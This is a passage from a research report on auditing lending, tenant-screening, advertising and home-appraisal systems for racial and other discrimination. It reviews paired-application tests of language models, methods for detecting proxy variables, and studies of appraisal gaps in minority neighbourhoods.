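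Three of the four models denied the minority-tract version significantly more often. The largest gap was for Hispanic tracts in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7 percent of the minority-tract versions and 34.0 percent of the white-tract versions. Instructions to avoid bias did not reliably help. The table shows the average gap in denial rates, in percentage points:

| Model | No extra instruction | Told to ignore the neighbourhood | Told to act as a fair lending examiner |
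| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.0 | 5.6 | 14.1 |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.6 | Near zero | 1.8 |

Mistral-7B's decisions seemed almost neutral, but its reasons for denial differed by tract. When it denied both the Hispanic-tract and white-tract versions of a New York application, it gave "Other" as a reason for 51.3 percent of the Hispanic-tract versions and 7.7 percent of the white-tract versions. An applicant who receives that reason has nothing specific to correct or dispute. Llama-Open-Finance-8B cited credit history more often for some minority tracts, although the applications contained no credit history.

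These results show that the models respond to racial composition when they are given it, but they probably overstate the effect it would have at a lender. The Fair Housing Act forbids lenders from using a neighbourhood's racial make-up, so a compliant lender would not put it in the prompt. The prompts also left out credit scores and savings, which may have made the models rely more on the neighbourhood. All four models were small, and Agarwal and colleagues did not use the prompt format that most of the models had been trained on.

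Name tests and neighbourhood tests can produce very different results for the same model. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) tested 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications with typically Black or white names and found no gap in decisions. They replicated their core findings on Llama-3.1-8B, which had the largest gaps in the neighbourhood test. Their applications included credit scores, so the use of names instead of neighbourhoods to signal race may not be the only reason the results differ.

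Tripathy and Buckmann also found that the models' internal calculations still differed between the two sets of names. Artificially amplifying that difference could reverse nearly all decisions in some tests. This suggests a model that passes a name test could fail after further training or a change in its instructions, though it doesn't mean that the models discriminate in ordinary use.

Language models can also affect a mortgage application before the decision. *MortarBench* (2026), a test of models that process loan files, inserted deposits from people with English or non-English names into bank statements. When asked which deposits might be foreign, the models picked those with non-English names more often than those with English names, by an average of 58.3 percentage points. A purpose-built system reduced the gap to 33.1 points. If a lender demanded extra paperwork for the deposits a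 model picked, the burden could fall more heavily on some national-origin groups.

### Recommending neighbourhoods and homes

Steering means directing people towards or away from neighbourhoods because of a protected trait. Samad, Lam and colleagues (2026) report in *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* that Liu and colleagues (2024) found GPT-4 steered Black and white homeseekers to areas where their own race was the majority, particularly in more segregated cities. GPT-4 also often directed people with housing vouchers to areas with fewer opportunities.

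Samad and colleagues, who work for the National Fair Housing Alliance, tested seven models from the period of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7. They asked each model for five ZIP codes in Chicago, Houston, Los Angeles or New York. Their prompts described the buyer as Black, Hispanic or white, or didn't mention race. When the prompts gave no other information about the buyer, at least one model steered Black and white buyers towards areas with more residents of their own race in every city.

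That finding is weaker than it sounds. Outside Los Angeles, generally only one of the seven models steered Black buyers in a given condition, and seven independent tests at the 5 percent level would produce at least one false alarm about 30 percent of the time. The results for families in Chicago are more concrete. GPT-4o and Claude sent Black families to mostly Black ZIP codes on the South Side, but sent other families with the same stated preferences mainly to the North Side. In Houston, adding preferences reversed the steering of Black buyers, so an audit's results in one city may not hold in another.

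*Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (Lo, 2026) found almost no difference when newer models chose from a fixed list. Lo gave two GPT-5.6 models and Claude Opus 5 invented New York renters, each with a list of 120 real apartments, and asked for the best five. The prompts for each renter differed only in the name or in whether the renter mentioned a voucher. One of the 48 planned comparisons showed a significant difference, and none of a further 105 comparisons of the recommended neighbourhoods did.

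The exception favoured voucher holders, to whom Claude recommended apartments about $28 a month cheaper. Repeating an identical request changed the results more than changing the renter's identity did. Lo estimates that the study could reliably detect only rent differences above about $350 a month, although the statistically significant voucher result suggests that some comparisons were more sensitive.

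These findings do not prove that newer models have stopped steering, because the tests differed. Lo's models chose from a supplied list, while the earlier models could choose any neighbourhood. Lo also signalled race through names, while Samad and colleagues stated it. Testing the same newer models on open-ended requests would help separate a change in the models from the effects of test design.

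Tenant screening seems to have received much less testing of this kind. An auditor could give a screening model identical rental histories with different names, then add a voucher to see whether the score reflects that a public agency will pay part of the rent. The voucher is legitimate information, so the auditor should not expect identical scores, but a lower score with the voucher would be hard to justify.

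### Pairs of advertisements

To test an advertising system, researchers can vary the advertisement and keep the intended audience the same. In *Discrimination through Optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) bought Facebook advertisements with the same targeting and budget but different text and images, then compared who saw them. Facebook did not report viewers' race, so the researchers used North Carolina voter records to build audiences in which Black and white voters lived in different regions. They then inferred the racial mix of viewers from their locations.

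The researchers ran housing advertisements that varied in whether the home was for rent or sale and how expensive it seemed. Facebook delivered them to audiences with different racial compositions, even though the researchers had requested the same audience. The differences were more extreme for job advertisements. Those for lumber work reached an audience that was 72 percent white and 90 percent male, while those for taxi work reached one that was 75 percent Black.

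To find out whether viewers' reactions caused the skew, Ali and colleagues made some images almost completely transparent. People could not see the pictures, but software could still read them, and the delivery remained skewed. The system was therefore predicting for itself who would find an image relevant. The experiment showed that an advertisement's content changed who saw it, but did not show which information about users produced the effect. Meta's settlement with the Justice Department concerned the same kind of delivery system.

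### Effects that matched pairs miss

A paired test is strongest as evidence of how a model treats an individual. If changing only the name on applications repeatedly turns approvals into denials, the name caused those denials, and the defendant cannot explain them by differences in income or debt. The test doesn't show that anyone intended the result, but it is much better evidence of disparate treatment than a raw gap in approval rates.

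Paired testing can entirely miss a disparity that comes from differences between real groups. The landlord in the earlier example rejects everyone with a criminal record. Changing an applicant's name never changes the decision, so the landlord passes every paired test but still rejects one group far more often than the other.

Paired tests can also miss proxies that work in combination. An auditor may change a name but leave the address, school and work history as they were. If the model infers race from those other inputs, its inference may hardly change. Replacing all of these inputs with values typical of another group would produce a larger effect, but it could also change income, debt and other legitimate measures of risk.

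## Finding the inputs that carry group information

To run a paired test, an auditor has to know which input to change. In a model with hundreds of inputs, the auditor must first find the ones that could stand in for a protected trait. Most methods measure how well an input predicts group membership. But whether a lender can defend using the input depends more on why it improves the model's predictions, which is harder to measure.

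### How lenders review inputs

To prevent disparate treatment, lenders rely on the review Black and colleagues describe. Staff read through the inputs, check correlations and sort the inputs into green, yellow and red lists. Lenders look for disparate impact separately by testing the whole model.

A careful reader will recognize a surname or a preferred language as a proxy for group membership, but may miss an input that sounds sensible. A single list of proxies also doesn't account for differences between places. Distance to work, for example, might reveal a good deal about race in Detroit and very little in a less segregated city.

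### Correlation, mutual information and prediction

Correlation measures how well a straight line describes the relationship between two things. In the two-ZIP market, the correlation between living in ZIP 1 and belonging to group A is 0.6, which a reviewer would notice. But suppose many disabled applicants live on the same fixed benefit, so their incomes fall in one narrow band, while other applicants' incomes fall above and below it. Income then hardly correlates with disability, even though an applicant whose income is inside the band is very likely to be disabled.

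Mutual information can detect a relationship of any shape. It measures how much knowing the input reduces uncertainty about the group:

I(X; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|X)

Here H is entropy, X is the input and Z is the group. For the two ZIP codes, the result is 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits, where 1 bit would mean that ZIP code reveals the group completely. The weakness is that mutual information averages over everyone, so a value that few people have adds little, even if it reveals a lot about their group. In census data that Sharma tested, 98 percent of the people whose native country was China were Asian or Pacific Islander. Yet the United States as native country had over four times as much mutual information with that group as China did, because it applied to far more people.

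An auditor can also train a second model to predict group membership from all the inputs together. A suitable measure of its success is the balanced error, the average of its error rates in the two groups, which is 50 percent for pure guesswork. This approach can sometimes rule out a disparity in advance, because any approval rule is itself a crude predictor of race: guess that everyone it rejects is Black and everyone it approves is white. For the lender that approved 60 percent of Black applicants and 72 percent of white applicants, that guess has a balanced error of

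(60% + 28%) / 2 = 44%

To fail the four-fifths rule at the same white approval rate, the lender would have to approve fewer than 57.6 percent of Black applicants, which would bring the balanced error below 42.8 percent. So if nothing can predict race from the inputs with a balanced error below 42.8 percent, no approval policy based on those inputs can fail the four-fifths rule at that approval rate.

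If the models an auditor tries can't predict group membership from the inputs, another model still might. When there are many inputs, the auditor's models usually can predict it. Credit and address data together, for example, predict race fairly well. The auditor then learns that a large disparity is possible, but not whether the lender's model produces one.

### A test for the most revealing values

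Sharma's test looks for the single most revealing part of a feature. The auditor divides the feature into regions, which can be categories, such as individual ZIP codes, or ranges, such as tenths of the applicants ranked by income. The auditor then finds the region with the highest share of group members and treats the feature as a proxy if

highest share of group members in any region ≥ T

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

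Here π is the group's share of all applicants. B is the strength of evidence the auditor requires, measured as the probability that a group member falls in the region divided by the probability that a non-member does. The formula comes from Bayes' rule. Before the auditor looks at the feature, the odds that an applicant belongs to the group are π to 1 − π. Learning that the applicant is in the region multiplies those odds by the region's strength of evidence. T is the group's share of applicants in the region when that strength is exactly B.

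A simpler rule would flag any region where at least 95 percent of people belong to the group, but it would demand far more evidence for small groups than for large ones:

| Group's share of applicants | Evidence a fixed 95% cut-off demands | Cut-off if B is always 19 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | 614 | 37% |
| 20% | 76 | 83% |
| 50% | 19 | 95% |
| 80% | 4.75 | 99% |

Under the fixed rule, a feature could be a very strong sign of membership in a 3 percent minority and still pass. Holding B constant lowers the cut-off for that group to 37 percent.

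Sharma compared the test with older measures on simulated features, using 10,000 records, ten regions and a group that made up 20 percent of the population. With B at 19, the threshold was 0.826. The group's share rose smoothly across the values of one feature. Another feature had a "local pocket", a narrow middle range with many group members, and a third had a revealing value that only 1 percent of people had.

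| Simulated feature | Correlation | Mutual information | Highest group share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smooth rise | 0.57 | 0.204 | 0.81 |
| Local pocket | 0.02 | 0.098 | 0.78 |
| Rare value | 0.16 | 0.009 | 0.74 |

Correlation missed the pocket almost entirely, while the new test gave a reading of 0.78. This was just under the threshold, because Sharma had set the true concentration exactly at the borderline. When Sharma raised the strength of evidence to about 40, the reading rose to 0.86, enough to flag the feature, and the correlation stayed at 0.02. Mutual information did better on the pocket than Sharma's argument would lead us to expect, with a score about half that for the smooth rise, but it nearly missed the rare value.

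Looking for the most extreme region can mislead, because small regions produce extreme shares by chance. If a ZIP code has three applicants and all three are Black, its share is 100 percent. Sharma therefore recommends using the lower end of a confidence interval and ignoring regions with few records. This gives the smallest communities the least protection. In the census data, it left out Cambodia and Laos as native countries, with 28 and 23 people, although both were above the threshold for Asian or Pacific Islander.

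Estimated race causes a further difficulty. Suppose an estimation method gives every group member a probability of 0.9 and everyone else 0.1. A region that is truly 95 percent group members then appears to be

0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86%

The auditor can compensate by lowering the threshold to 86 percent, but only if BISG's errors are unrelated to the feature being tested. BISG uses the applicant's address, so the correction fails when that feature is ZIP code. Mortgage lenders can avoid this problem because they have reported race for most applicants. Tenant-screening companies usually can't avoid it, even though ZIP code is the input they would most want to test.

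The lender also chooses B's value. Sharma, whose employer Upstart sells lending technology, suggests taking reference points from inputs that lenders already accept, such as credit scores, and setting two levels of B to sort inputs into low, medium and high risk. That would make reviews more consistent, but the more an accepted input reveals about race, the more a new one would be allowed to reveal.

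### Adjusting an input instead of deleting it

Sharma proposes adding a correction to each applicant's value for a proxy instead of deleting the proxy. A second model calculates the correction from the applicant's other inputs. It is trained to reduce the highest group share in any region while keeping the corrections small. Only the training stage uses group data.

In simulations with a strongly predictive proxy, the adjusted input kept 68 to 90 percent of the accuracy that deletion would have lost. Sharma also tried the method on Californian census data, predicting who earned more than $50,000. The lowest levels of education were a proxy for belonging to "some other race", but only when B was reduced to 3. Deleting education lowered the model's chance of ranking a random high earner above a random low earner from 89.6 to 88.7 percent. One version of the method kept between 51 and 89 percent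 of education's contribution, depending on the strength of the adjustment.

The adjustment therefore seems to reduce accuracy only modestly, but it has other drawbacks. Two applicants with the same education can receive different adjusted values because their other inputs differ, which would be awkward to explain to someone entitled to specific reasons for a denial. And since the correction is calculated from the other inputs, it doesn't remove the group information those inputs carry in combination.

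### Association and mechanism

In the two-ZIP market, each group is half the population and ZIP 1 is 80 percent group A. ZIP code is a pure proxy because it predicts default only by tracking group membership. It still passes Sharma's test when B is 19, which sets the threshold at 95 percent. A share of 80 percent corresponds to a B of 4, so a lender that set B at 3 would flag ZIP code.

A lower B would not fix the underlying problem. In the version of the market where floods add four points to everyone's risk in ZIP 1, ZIP code is partly legitimate, but every measure of association stays the same:

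| Measure | ZIP code without floods | ZIP code with floods |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation with group | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Mutual information with group | 0.28 bits | 0.28 bits |
| Highest group share | 80% | 80% |
| Weight on ZIP 1 | 6 points | 10 points |
| Weight after controlling for group | 0 points | 4 points |

The first three rows describe *association*, which depends only on who lives where. The last two describe *mechanism*, the reason the input predicts default, which an auditor can learn only from data on who defaulted. Association screens still help an auditor decide which inputs to examine, and a lender can run them before it builds a model because they need no outcome data.

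In real data, ZIP code will probably fail the test. If 13 percent of a national lender's applicants are Black, the threshold at B = 19 is about 74 percent. A single ZIP code with a higher share of Black applicants is enough to flag the whole feature, even in a model that uses location only to estimate flood damage.

### Proxies made of several inputs

A complex proxy can be strong even if each of its inputs is weak. Suppose a group makes up 20 percent of applicants, and that its members are 1.5 times as likely as other people to have each of eight characteristics. Among people with any one of them, the group's share is only 27 percent. If the characteristics are independent within each group, someone with all eight provides evidence of

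1.5⁸ = 25.6

That is above 19, and the chance that this person belongs to the group is 87 percent. Sharma's test would pass all eight inputs. Most of the lenders in Black and colleagues' study respond to a disparity by removing one input at a time and retraining the model, which would leave seven of the eight in place.

Datta and colleagues wrote a program that searches the model for such combinations. It checks every part that produces an intermediate result against their thresholds for association and influence.

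In one trial, they treated census data on income as if it recorded loan decisions, removed gender and trained a decision tree, a model that asks a series of yes-or-no questions. The tree's first question was about relationship status, with possible values including "husband" and "wife". Their program, which can repair a model by replacing part of it with a constant, replaced a later question about education. This made the relationship question less influential but left it in the tree, so a model can meet the thresholds and still contain an obvious proxy.

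The search can take impractically long on complicated models, and Datta and colleagues did not design it for deep learning, which includes language models. It also assumes an honest developer, because a dishonest one who knew how the search worked could write the program so that no single part looked suspicious.

Yeom and colleagues made the search fast for linear models, which add up weighted inputs. They allow a proxy to include any fraction of each term:

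P = α₁β₁X₁ + α₂β₂X₂ + … + αₙβₙXₙ, with each α between 0 and 1

The βs are the model's weights. Association is the squared correlation between P and the protected trait, and influence is the variance of P divided by the variance of the model's output. Finding the strongest proxy is then a standard optimisation problem, which took less than a second to solve on the paper's data. An approximate version never misses a proxy above the thresholds, though it can raise false alarms.

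They tested the method on a model that predicted violent crime in 1,994 American communities from 90 inputs. The protected trait was the difference between a community's Black and white population shares. The strongest single input had an association of 0.73 with this trait, but a combination of 58 inputs reached 0.85 and had an influence of 0.34. Another combination had an influence of 14.5, meaning that it varied far more than the model's output. Other inputs cancelled most of its effect, so removing one of them could make that effect appear in the output.

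Yeom and colleagues also let the auditor exempt an input that is justified in its own right. They tried this on an imitation of a Chicago police model that scored people's risk of involvement in a shooting. Once they exempted gang membership, no remaining proxy for race had an association of 0.033 or more. A mortgage lender could likewise exempt the debt-to-income ratio and check for remaining proxies. In the crime model, by contrast, exempting any one of the related inputs made little difference because so many of them carried the same information.

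### Dividing a disparity among inputs

Attribution methods start from the disparity and work back to the inputs. In a linear model the calculation is exact. Each input contributes its weight multiplied by the difference between the groups' averages. In the two-ZIP market with floods, the model predicts an average risk of 20 percent for group A and 14 percent for group B, and ZIP code accounts for the whole gap:

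10 points × (0.8 − 0.2) = 6 points

Of those 6 points, 2.4 come from floods and 3.6 from group membership, but the attribution doesn't separate them. It identifies the input that carries the disparity, so the lender still has to refit the model with a control for group to learn how much of the disparity is legitimate.

In learned models, inputs interact, so there may be no unique way to divide the gap among them. Suppose a model rejects only applicants who have both a short credit history and an address in ZIP 1, and this creates a 10-point gap in approvals. Ignoring either input would remove the whole gap, so each seems responsible for all 10 points. Shapley values, a method from game theory, are computed by adding the inputs in every possible order and averaging the effect of each, which assigns 5 points to each input here. This way of dividing the gap is reasonable, but it is only a convention.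 If two inputs are near-duplicates, such as ZIP code and local house prices, retraining may shift weight from one to the other and change the attribution while the decisions stay almost the same.

A related method, developed by Adler and colleagues and summarised by Datta and colleagues, starts from the protected trait. It obscures everything in the data that could reveal the trait and measures how much accuracy the model loses. This captures the combined effect of all proxies and does not require access to the model's code. However, the auditor must first find the relationships between the trait and the inputs, so a proxy that the auditor's method cannot learn stays in the data.

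### The input accountability test

In *Algorithmic Accountability*, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues propose a direct test of whether an input is justified. They base it on *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), a Supreme Court case about a prison system that set minimum heights and weights for guards. The system wanted strong guards and argued that size indicated strength. The rule excluded many women. The Court accepted that strength could be a legitimate requirement, but the system had no evidence linking its limits to the strength the job needed.

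Bartlett and colleagues read the case as requiring that the target be legitimate and that the input not penalise members of a protected group who are qualified in that target. They find the same reasoning in decisions against redlining. Creditworthiness can justify a racial disparity in lending, but a correlation between neighbourhood and risk does not justify refusing everyone in a neighbourhood. They object to HUD's 2019 proposal to accept a model's predictive power as part of a defence, because a redlined map can also be predictive.

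The test has three steps:

1. Choose a legitimate target, such as creditworthiness.
2. Use a regression to split the input into the part that the target explains and a remainder.
3. Check whether the remainder correlates with the protected trait. If it does, the input fails.

Suppose the two-ZIP market has two types of borrower, high-risk borrowers who default 25 percent of the time and low-risk borrowers who default 5 percent of the time. Three-quarters of group A and one-quarter of group B are high-risk, which gives the groups their usual default rates of 20 and 10 percent. Within each group, ZIP code is unrelated to risk, but savings are related to it. In both groups, 80 percent of high-risk borrowers and 20 percent of low-risk borrowers have little saved.

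| Input | Group A | Group B | Gap | Gap left after removing true risk | Gap left after removing actual default |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lives in ZIP 1 | 80% | 20% | 60 points | 45 points | 59 points |
| Has little saved | 65% | 35% | 30 points | 0 points | 28 points |

The test works well if the lender knows each borrower's true risk. ZIP code fails because, among low-risk borrowers, members of group A are four times as likely as members of group B to live in ZIP 1. Savings pass because differences in risk fully explain why group A more often has little saved.

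But lenders never observe true risk, only whether someone defaulted, and most high-risk borrowers repay. When the lender uses actual default as the target, savings fail the test almost as clearly as ZIP code does. A strict version of the test would then exclude nearly every input that differs between groups, including those with the best justification. Bartlett and colleagues recognise that errors in measuring the target are a challenge, and that almost any correlation is statistically significant in very large datasets. The test is therefore more convincing where the employer or lender can measure the target directly, as the prison could have done by testing applicants' strength.

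The test's legal basis is also an interpretation of *Dothard*, an employment case in which the Supreme Court did not ask for any calculation of this kind. In a housing case, the result would probably matter most at the second step, where a lender has to justify its practice. Passing the test would not stop a challenger from proposing a less discriminatory alternative at the third step.

Examining inputs one at a time also leaves combinations untested. An auditor could apply the same three steps to the model's final score, which includes the effect of every combination, but then could not tell which inputs were responsible.

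### Text and language models

All of these methods require a list of inputs, which a language model reading a tenant's letter or a bank statement does not have. Its input is a string of words, and group information may lie in a name, a church donation, a dialect or the way these occur together. Deleting every revealing word could remove most of the document.

Sharma suggests applying the same idea to each document. A classifier would estimate the probability that the writer belongs to a protected group. If the probability was too high, another program would rewrite the text before it reached the language model, for example by removing references to race or putting dialect into standard English. Sharma presents this as a direction for research and reports no experiment. Rewriting might change the meaning, and an applicant could reasonably object to a decision based on words they did not write.

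Methods for looking inside the model exist, but they are less developed than those for decision trees or linear models. Tripathy and Buckmann's mortgage experiment, which amplified a model's internal response to names, came close to Datta and colleagues' approach. But Datta and colleagues measure influence by substituting a value from another real person, whereas an amplified signal may be stronger than any real mortgage application would produce.

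A lender or landlord can make inputs easier to screen by limiting what the language model does. If it only extracts set fields from documents, such as monthly income or the number of late rent payments, and a separate model makes the decision, an auditor can screen those fields like any other inputs. The auditor also has to check whether the extraction makes more errors for some groups than for others. If the language model reads the whole file and recommends a decision, there are few separate inputs to screen, so the auditor has to rely mainly on paired tests and comparisons of outcomes between groups.

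## Home appraisals and the problem of biased training targets

An auditor who screens a model's inputs usually assumes that its target is unbiased. That assumption is risky in home valuation, where the target is either a sale price or an appraiser's opinion, and both may already depend on the race of the people who live nearby. A model could then predict its target perfectly and still reproduce discrimination. Research on appraisals is the best guide to whether this happens, but the studies disagree, largely because they compare appraisals with different benchmarks.

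### How an appraiser reaches a value

Once a buyer and seller agree on a price, the buyer's lender orders an appraisal to check that the home is worth enough to secure the loan. *Home Purchase Appraisals in Minority Neighborhoods* (Grodzicki, Cannon and colleagues, 2024) describes the method that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac require for the mortgages they buy. The appraiser usually visits the home and then picks similar homes that sold recently, known as comparables. The appraiser adjusts the price of each comparable for its differences from the home, then weighs the adjusted prices to reach a single value.

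Suppose a couple agrees to pay $300,000 for a house. A comparable house sold ten months ago for $280,000, but it has one fewer bathroom, so the appraiser adds $8,000. Local prices have risen 5 percent since that sale, so the appraiser adds another $14,000, for an adjusted price of $302,000. An appraiser who skips the adjustment for time arrives at $288,000, below the contract price.

Lenders must base the loan on the lower of the appraised value and the contract price, so an appraisal above the contract price changes almost nothing. But if a home under contract for $300,000 is appraised at $288,000, a lender willing to finance 80 percent of its value would offer $230,400 instead of $240,000. The buyers would then have to find another $9,600, persuade the seller to accept less, or give up the purchase.

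Race could affect the appraised value through the choice of comparables, for instance if an appraiser uses only sales inside a Black neighbourhood when a better match just outside it sold for more. It could also affect the appraiser's adjustments. Even if the appraiser does everything correctly and nothing in the file looks wrong, the comparables could have sold for less because many buyers avoid Black neighbourhoods.

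### What homes sell for in Black neighbourhoods

The best-known estimate of the market's discount on homes in Black neighbourhoods comes from *The Devaluation of Assets in Black Neighborhoods* (Perry, Rothwell and Harshbarger, 2018), a study by the Brookings Institution and Gallup. In the average metropolitan area, homes in neighbourhoods that were half Black were worth roughly half as much as homes in neighbourhoods with no Black residents. Perry and colleagues controlled for the homes' features, such as age and number of bedrooms, and for neighbourhood amenities, including school test scores, commuting times and restaurants, which together explained about half of the gap. The remaining difference was 23 percent, or about $48,000 per home and $156 billion in total.

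They deliberately left residents' income out of the main model. They argued that people from elsewhere in the metropolitan area can also buy in a neighbourhood, so controlling for local income would test whether current residents can afford the homes, not whether the market undervalues those homes.

Researchers at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, objected that the study confused race with economic status. Brookings' *Biased appraisals and the devaluation of housing in Black neighborhoods* reports that AEI's reanalysis grouped neighbourhoods by income, which reduced the study's estimate from 23 percent to 16 percent, and that also replacing nearly all of the control variables reduced it to 9 percent. Brookings responded that AEI got these results mainly by discarding neighbourhoods with incomes below 70 percent or above 110 percent of the metropolitan median,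 which removes poor Black areas and rich white ones. When Perry and colleagues added income and education to their own model without dropping any neighbourhoods, the estimate for Black population share did not change.

Brookings has the stronger argument about income, and even AEI's lowest figure is not zero. A more serious weakness is that the controls capture the homes' condition only through rough measures such as age and heating. *Racial Disparities in Automated Valuation Models* (Zhu, Neal and Young, 2024) used aerial images to rate the exteriors of homes in Atlanta. It rated 46 percent of single-family homes in majority-Black neighbourhoods as poor, compared with 34 percent in majority-white ones. Part of the 23 percent may therefore reflect repairs that buyers would have to pay for. But condition may also be a bad control, because owners can borrow less for maintenance when the market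 undervalues their homes.

Howell and Korver-Glenn's *Appraised* (2022) reported a much larger gap using appraisals from metropolitan areas of at least 500,000 people. Appraisers valued homes in white neighbourhoods at $371,000 more than similar homes in communities of color with the same socioeconomic status and comparable amenities. The controls listed in eruka's *2022 Appraised Update* (2023), which uses the same method, include the number of rooms, the year built, poverty, employment and parks, but not household income or the condition of the home.

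Purchase appraisals are usually close to the contract price, so most of a gap in appraised values is probably a gap in what buyers pay, even though the title suggests a finding about appraisers. An earlier study, *The Increasing Effect of Neighborhood Racial Composition on Housing Values, 1980–2015*, links appraisal methods to prices. It found that racial composition predicted home values more strongly in 2015 than in 1980, and attributed this to the use of comparables, which it argued carries old racial valuations into new ones. That mechanism is plausible, but the study used owners' estimates of their home values from census data, so it did not observe appraisers choosing comparables.

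### Appraisals below the contract price

To separate appraisers' bias from bias in market prices, researchers compare the appraisal with the price the buyer and seller have already agreed. If buyers pay less in a Black neighbourhood, the contract price is already lower, and an appraisal that matches it counts as fair. The comparison can reveal bias that appraisers add, but not bias already in the contract price.

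Freddie Mac's *Racial and Ethnic Valuation Gaps in Home Purchase Appraisals* (2021) covers more than 12 million purchase appraisals from 2015 to 2020:

| | Share appraised below the contract price |
| --- | --- |
| Homes in white census tracts | 7.4% |
| Homes in Black tracts | 12.5% |
| Homes in Latino tracts | 15.4% |
| White applicants | 6.5% |
| Black applicants | 8.6% |
| Latino applicants | 9.5% |

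The gaps are larger between neighbourhoods than between applicants. This makes sense because, in a purchase, the appraiser assesses the seller's home and may know nothing about the buyer except a name on the contract.

Freddie Mac tested several explanations for low appraisals other than bias. One was that Black and Latino buyers might overpay, which would make an accurate appraisal look low. But among homes that sold more than once, the estimated overpayment since 2008 was only 0.05 percent for Black buyers and 0.39 percent for Latino buyers. The average distance to comparable homes was shorter in minority tracts, so appraisers did not have to look farther for them there.

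Freddie Mac also checked whether a few bad appraisers were responsible for the gap. Of the 934 who had valued enough homes in both Black and white tracts for a meaningful test, 54 percent had a statistically significant gap, compared with the roughly 5 percent expected by chance. The gap is clearly widespread among appraisers, but prejudice is not necessarily the cause. The test compared each appraiser's raw rates, so if homes in Black tracts are harder to value, even careful and unprejudiced appraisers would show a gap. Freddie Mac's follow-up, *Racial & Ethnic Valuation Gaps in Home Purchase Appraisals* (2022), used fuller statistical models and still found low appraisals more likely in minority tracts.

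Grodzicki and colleagues, economists at the Federal Housing Finance Agency, had richer data and could follow individual appraisers over time. Without controls, low appraisals were 66 percent more likely in a tract that was half Black than in one with no Black residents. Controlling for the home, the comparables, the neighbourhood, the local market and the individual appraiser removed 64 percent of that gap, but low appraisals were still at least 23 percent more likely in the half-Black tract.

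Recent local changes missing from the data could still explain the remainder. Grodzicki and colleagues therefore based another estimate on each tract's Black population share in 1970, which predicts today's share but should have little to do with recent changes in the housing market. This reduced the estimated effect to 13 percent. The method assumes that a tract's 1970 share is not otherwise linked to the condition of its homes today, which is debatable because decades of underinvestment could connect the two.

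The effect largely disappeared when appraisers had worked in the neighbourhood before, and when many other appraisals had taken place there recently. General experience made no difference. Appraisers seem to make these errors in Black neighbourhoods mostly when they know little about them, which a lack of information explains better than hostility does. That would not necessarily excuse them legally, since an appraiser who fills gaps in their knowledge with assumptions based on the residents' race is still treating the neighbourhood worse because of race.

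A good part of the gap comes from how appraisers adjust for the age of comparable sales. *Underappraisal Disparities and Time Adjustments to Comparable Sales Prices in Mortgage Appraisals* (Doerner and Susin, 2024) examines about 988,000 purchase appraisals from a period of rising prices. Appraisers made this adjustment in only about 10 percent of cases, and less often in minority neighbourhoods. They mostly made it when the appraisal would otherwise have fallen below the contract price, as in the $288,000 example. The limited use of these adjustments accounts for as much as 67 percent of the disparity in Black neighbourhoods and 49 percent in Hispanic ones. Doerner and Susin call the problem correctable, since an appraiser can take the adjustment from a local price index. Their analysis does not establish why appraisers are less likely to use it to bring an appraisal up to the contract price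 in Black neighbourhoods.

*Mind the Appraisal Gap* (Jackson, 2024) compared low appraisals by the buyer's race and by neighbourhood. In majority-minority neighbourhoods, minority buyers were nearly twice as likely as white buyers to receive a low appraisal. Outside those neighbourhoods, Black and Hispanic buyers were less likely than white buyers to receive one. An appraiser who just disliked Black buyers would give them low appraisals in both places, so the pattern suggests that the homes, the sellers or the area also matter. Jackson, an economist at a bank regulator, warns against treating the disparities as proof of discrimination.

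Low appraisals do damage, whatever their cause. Jackson found that a low appraisal more than doubles an applicant's chance of being denied credit, and that Black and Hispanic applicants were more likely than white applicants to be denied after a low appraisal. But research cited by Fannie Mae found that even a slightly low appraisal led to renegotiation more than half the time, generally in the buyer's favour. The seller then bears the loss, and Freddie Mac's data do not record the seller's race.

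### Refinancing, where the appraiser meets the owner

Refinancings are a better setting than purchases for detecting bias against a person, because the owner is usually home when the appraiser visits and no contract price anchors the result. But without a contract price, researchers need another benchmark, and most have used an automated valuation model (AVM).

Williamson and Palim (2022), in *Appraising the Appraisal*, compared 1.8 million refinance appraisals from 2019 and 2020 with estimates from two of Fannie Mae's automated valuation models. Typical differences were small. In majority-Black neighbourhoods, the median appraisal was 0.25 percent below the first model's estimate for Black owners and 1.84 percent above it for white owners. The clearest gap was in high appraisals. In those neighbourhoods, appraisals were at least 10 percent above the model's estimate for 23 percent of white-owned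 homes and 13 percent of Black-owned homes. Appraisals at least 10 percent below the model's estimate were about equally common for all groups.

Favouring white owners is still unequal treatment, because a higher appraisal lets them borrow more. But Williamson and Palim did not control for differences between homes, and they acknowledge that gentrification could explain the pattern if white owners live on the blocks where prices are rising fastest. Their review of overvalued homes offers tentative evidence on this point. For white owners in Black neighbourhoods, the most common specific error was choosing comparables from too far away, while for Black owners it was choosing homes that were physically too different.

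The benchmark may also contain appraisers' bias, because Fannie Mae built its AVMs with a database of more than 54 million appraisals. If appraisers undervalued every home in Black neighbourhoods by 5 percent, a model trained on their work could learn to do the same, and the comparison would then show no gap. The study is therefore much better at detecting different treatment of owners within a neighbourhood than undervaluation of the whole neighbourhood.

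Ambrose, Conklin and colleagues (2022) faced the same difficulty with older data in *Do Appraiser and Borrower Race Affect Valuation?*. They examined more than 220,000 homes refinanced between 2000 and 2007 by New Century, a subprime lender, and inferred each appraiser's race from their name. Appraisals relative to a commercial AVM were 0.9 percentage points lower for Black owners than for white owners, after controlling for property, location and date. The researchers then compared the AVM with sale prices and found signs that it undervalued the homes of non-white owners. Correcting for this raised the estimated discount to 3.6 percentage points.

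The appraiser's race made little difference. In a later summary, *Do Appraiser and Borrower Race Affect Mortgage Collateral Valuation?*, Ambrose and colleagues estimate that white appraisers discounted Black owners' homes by 4.2 points and Black appraisers by 4.1. On a home that would have been appraised at $278,000 for a white owner, the discount is about $11,200. They conclude that hiring more minority appraisers may not solve the problem. They also found no systematic bias on purchase loans, where the appraiser could see the contract price.

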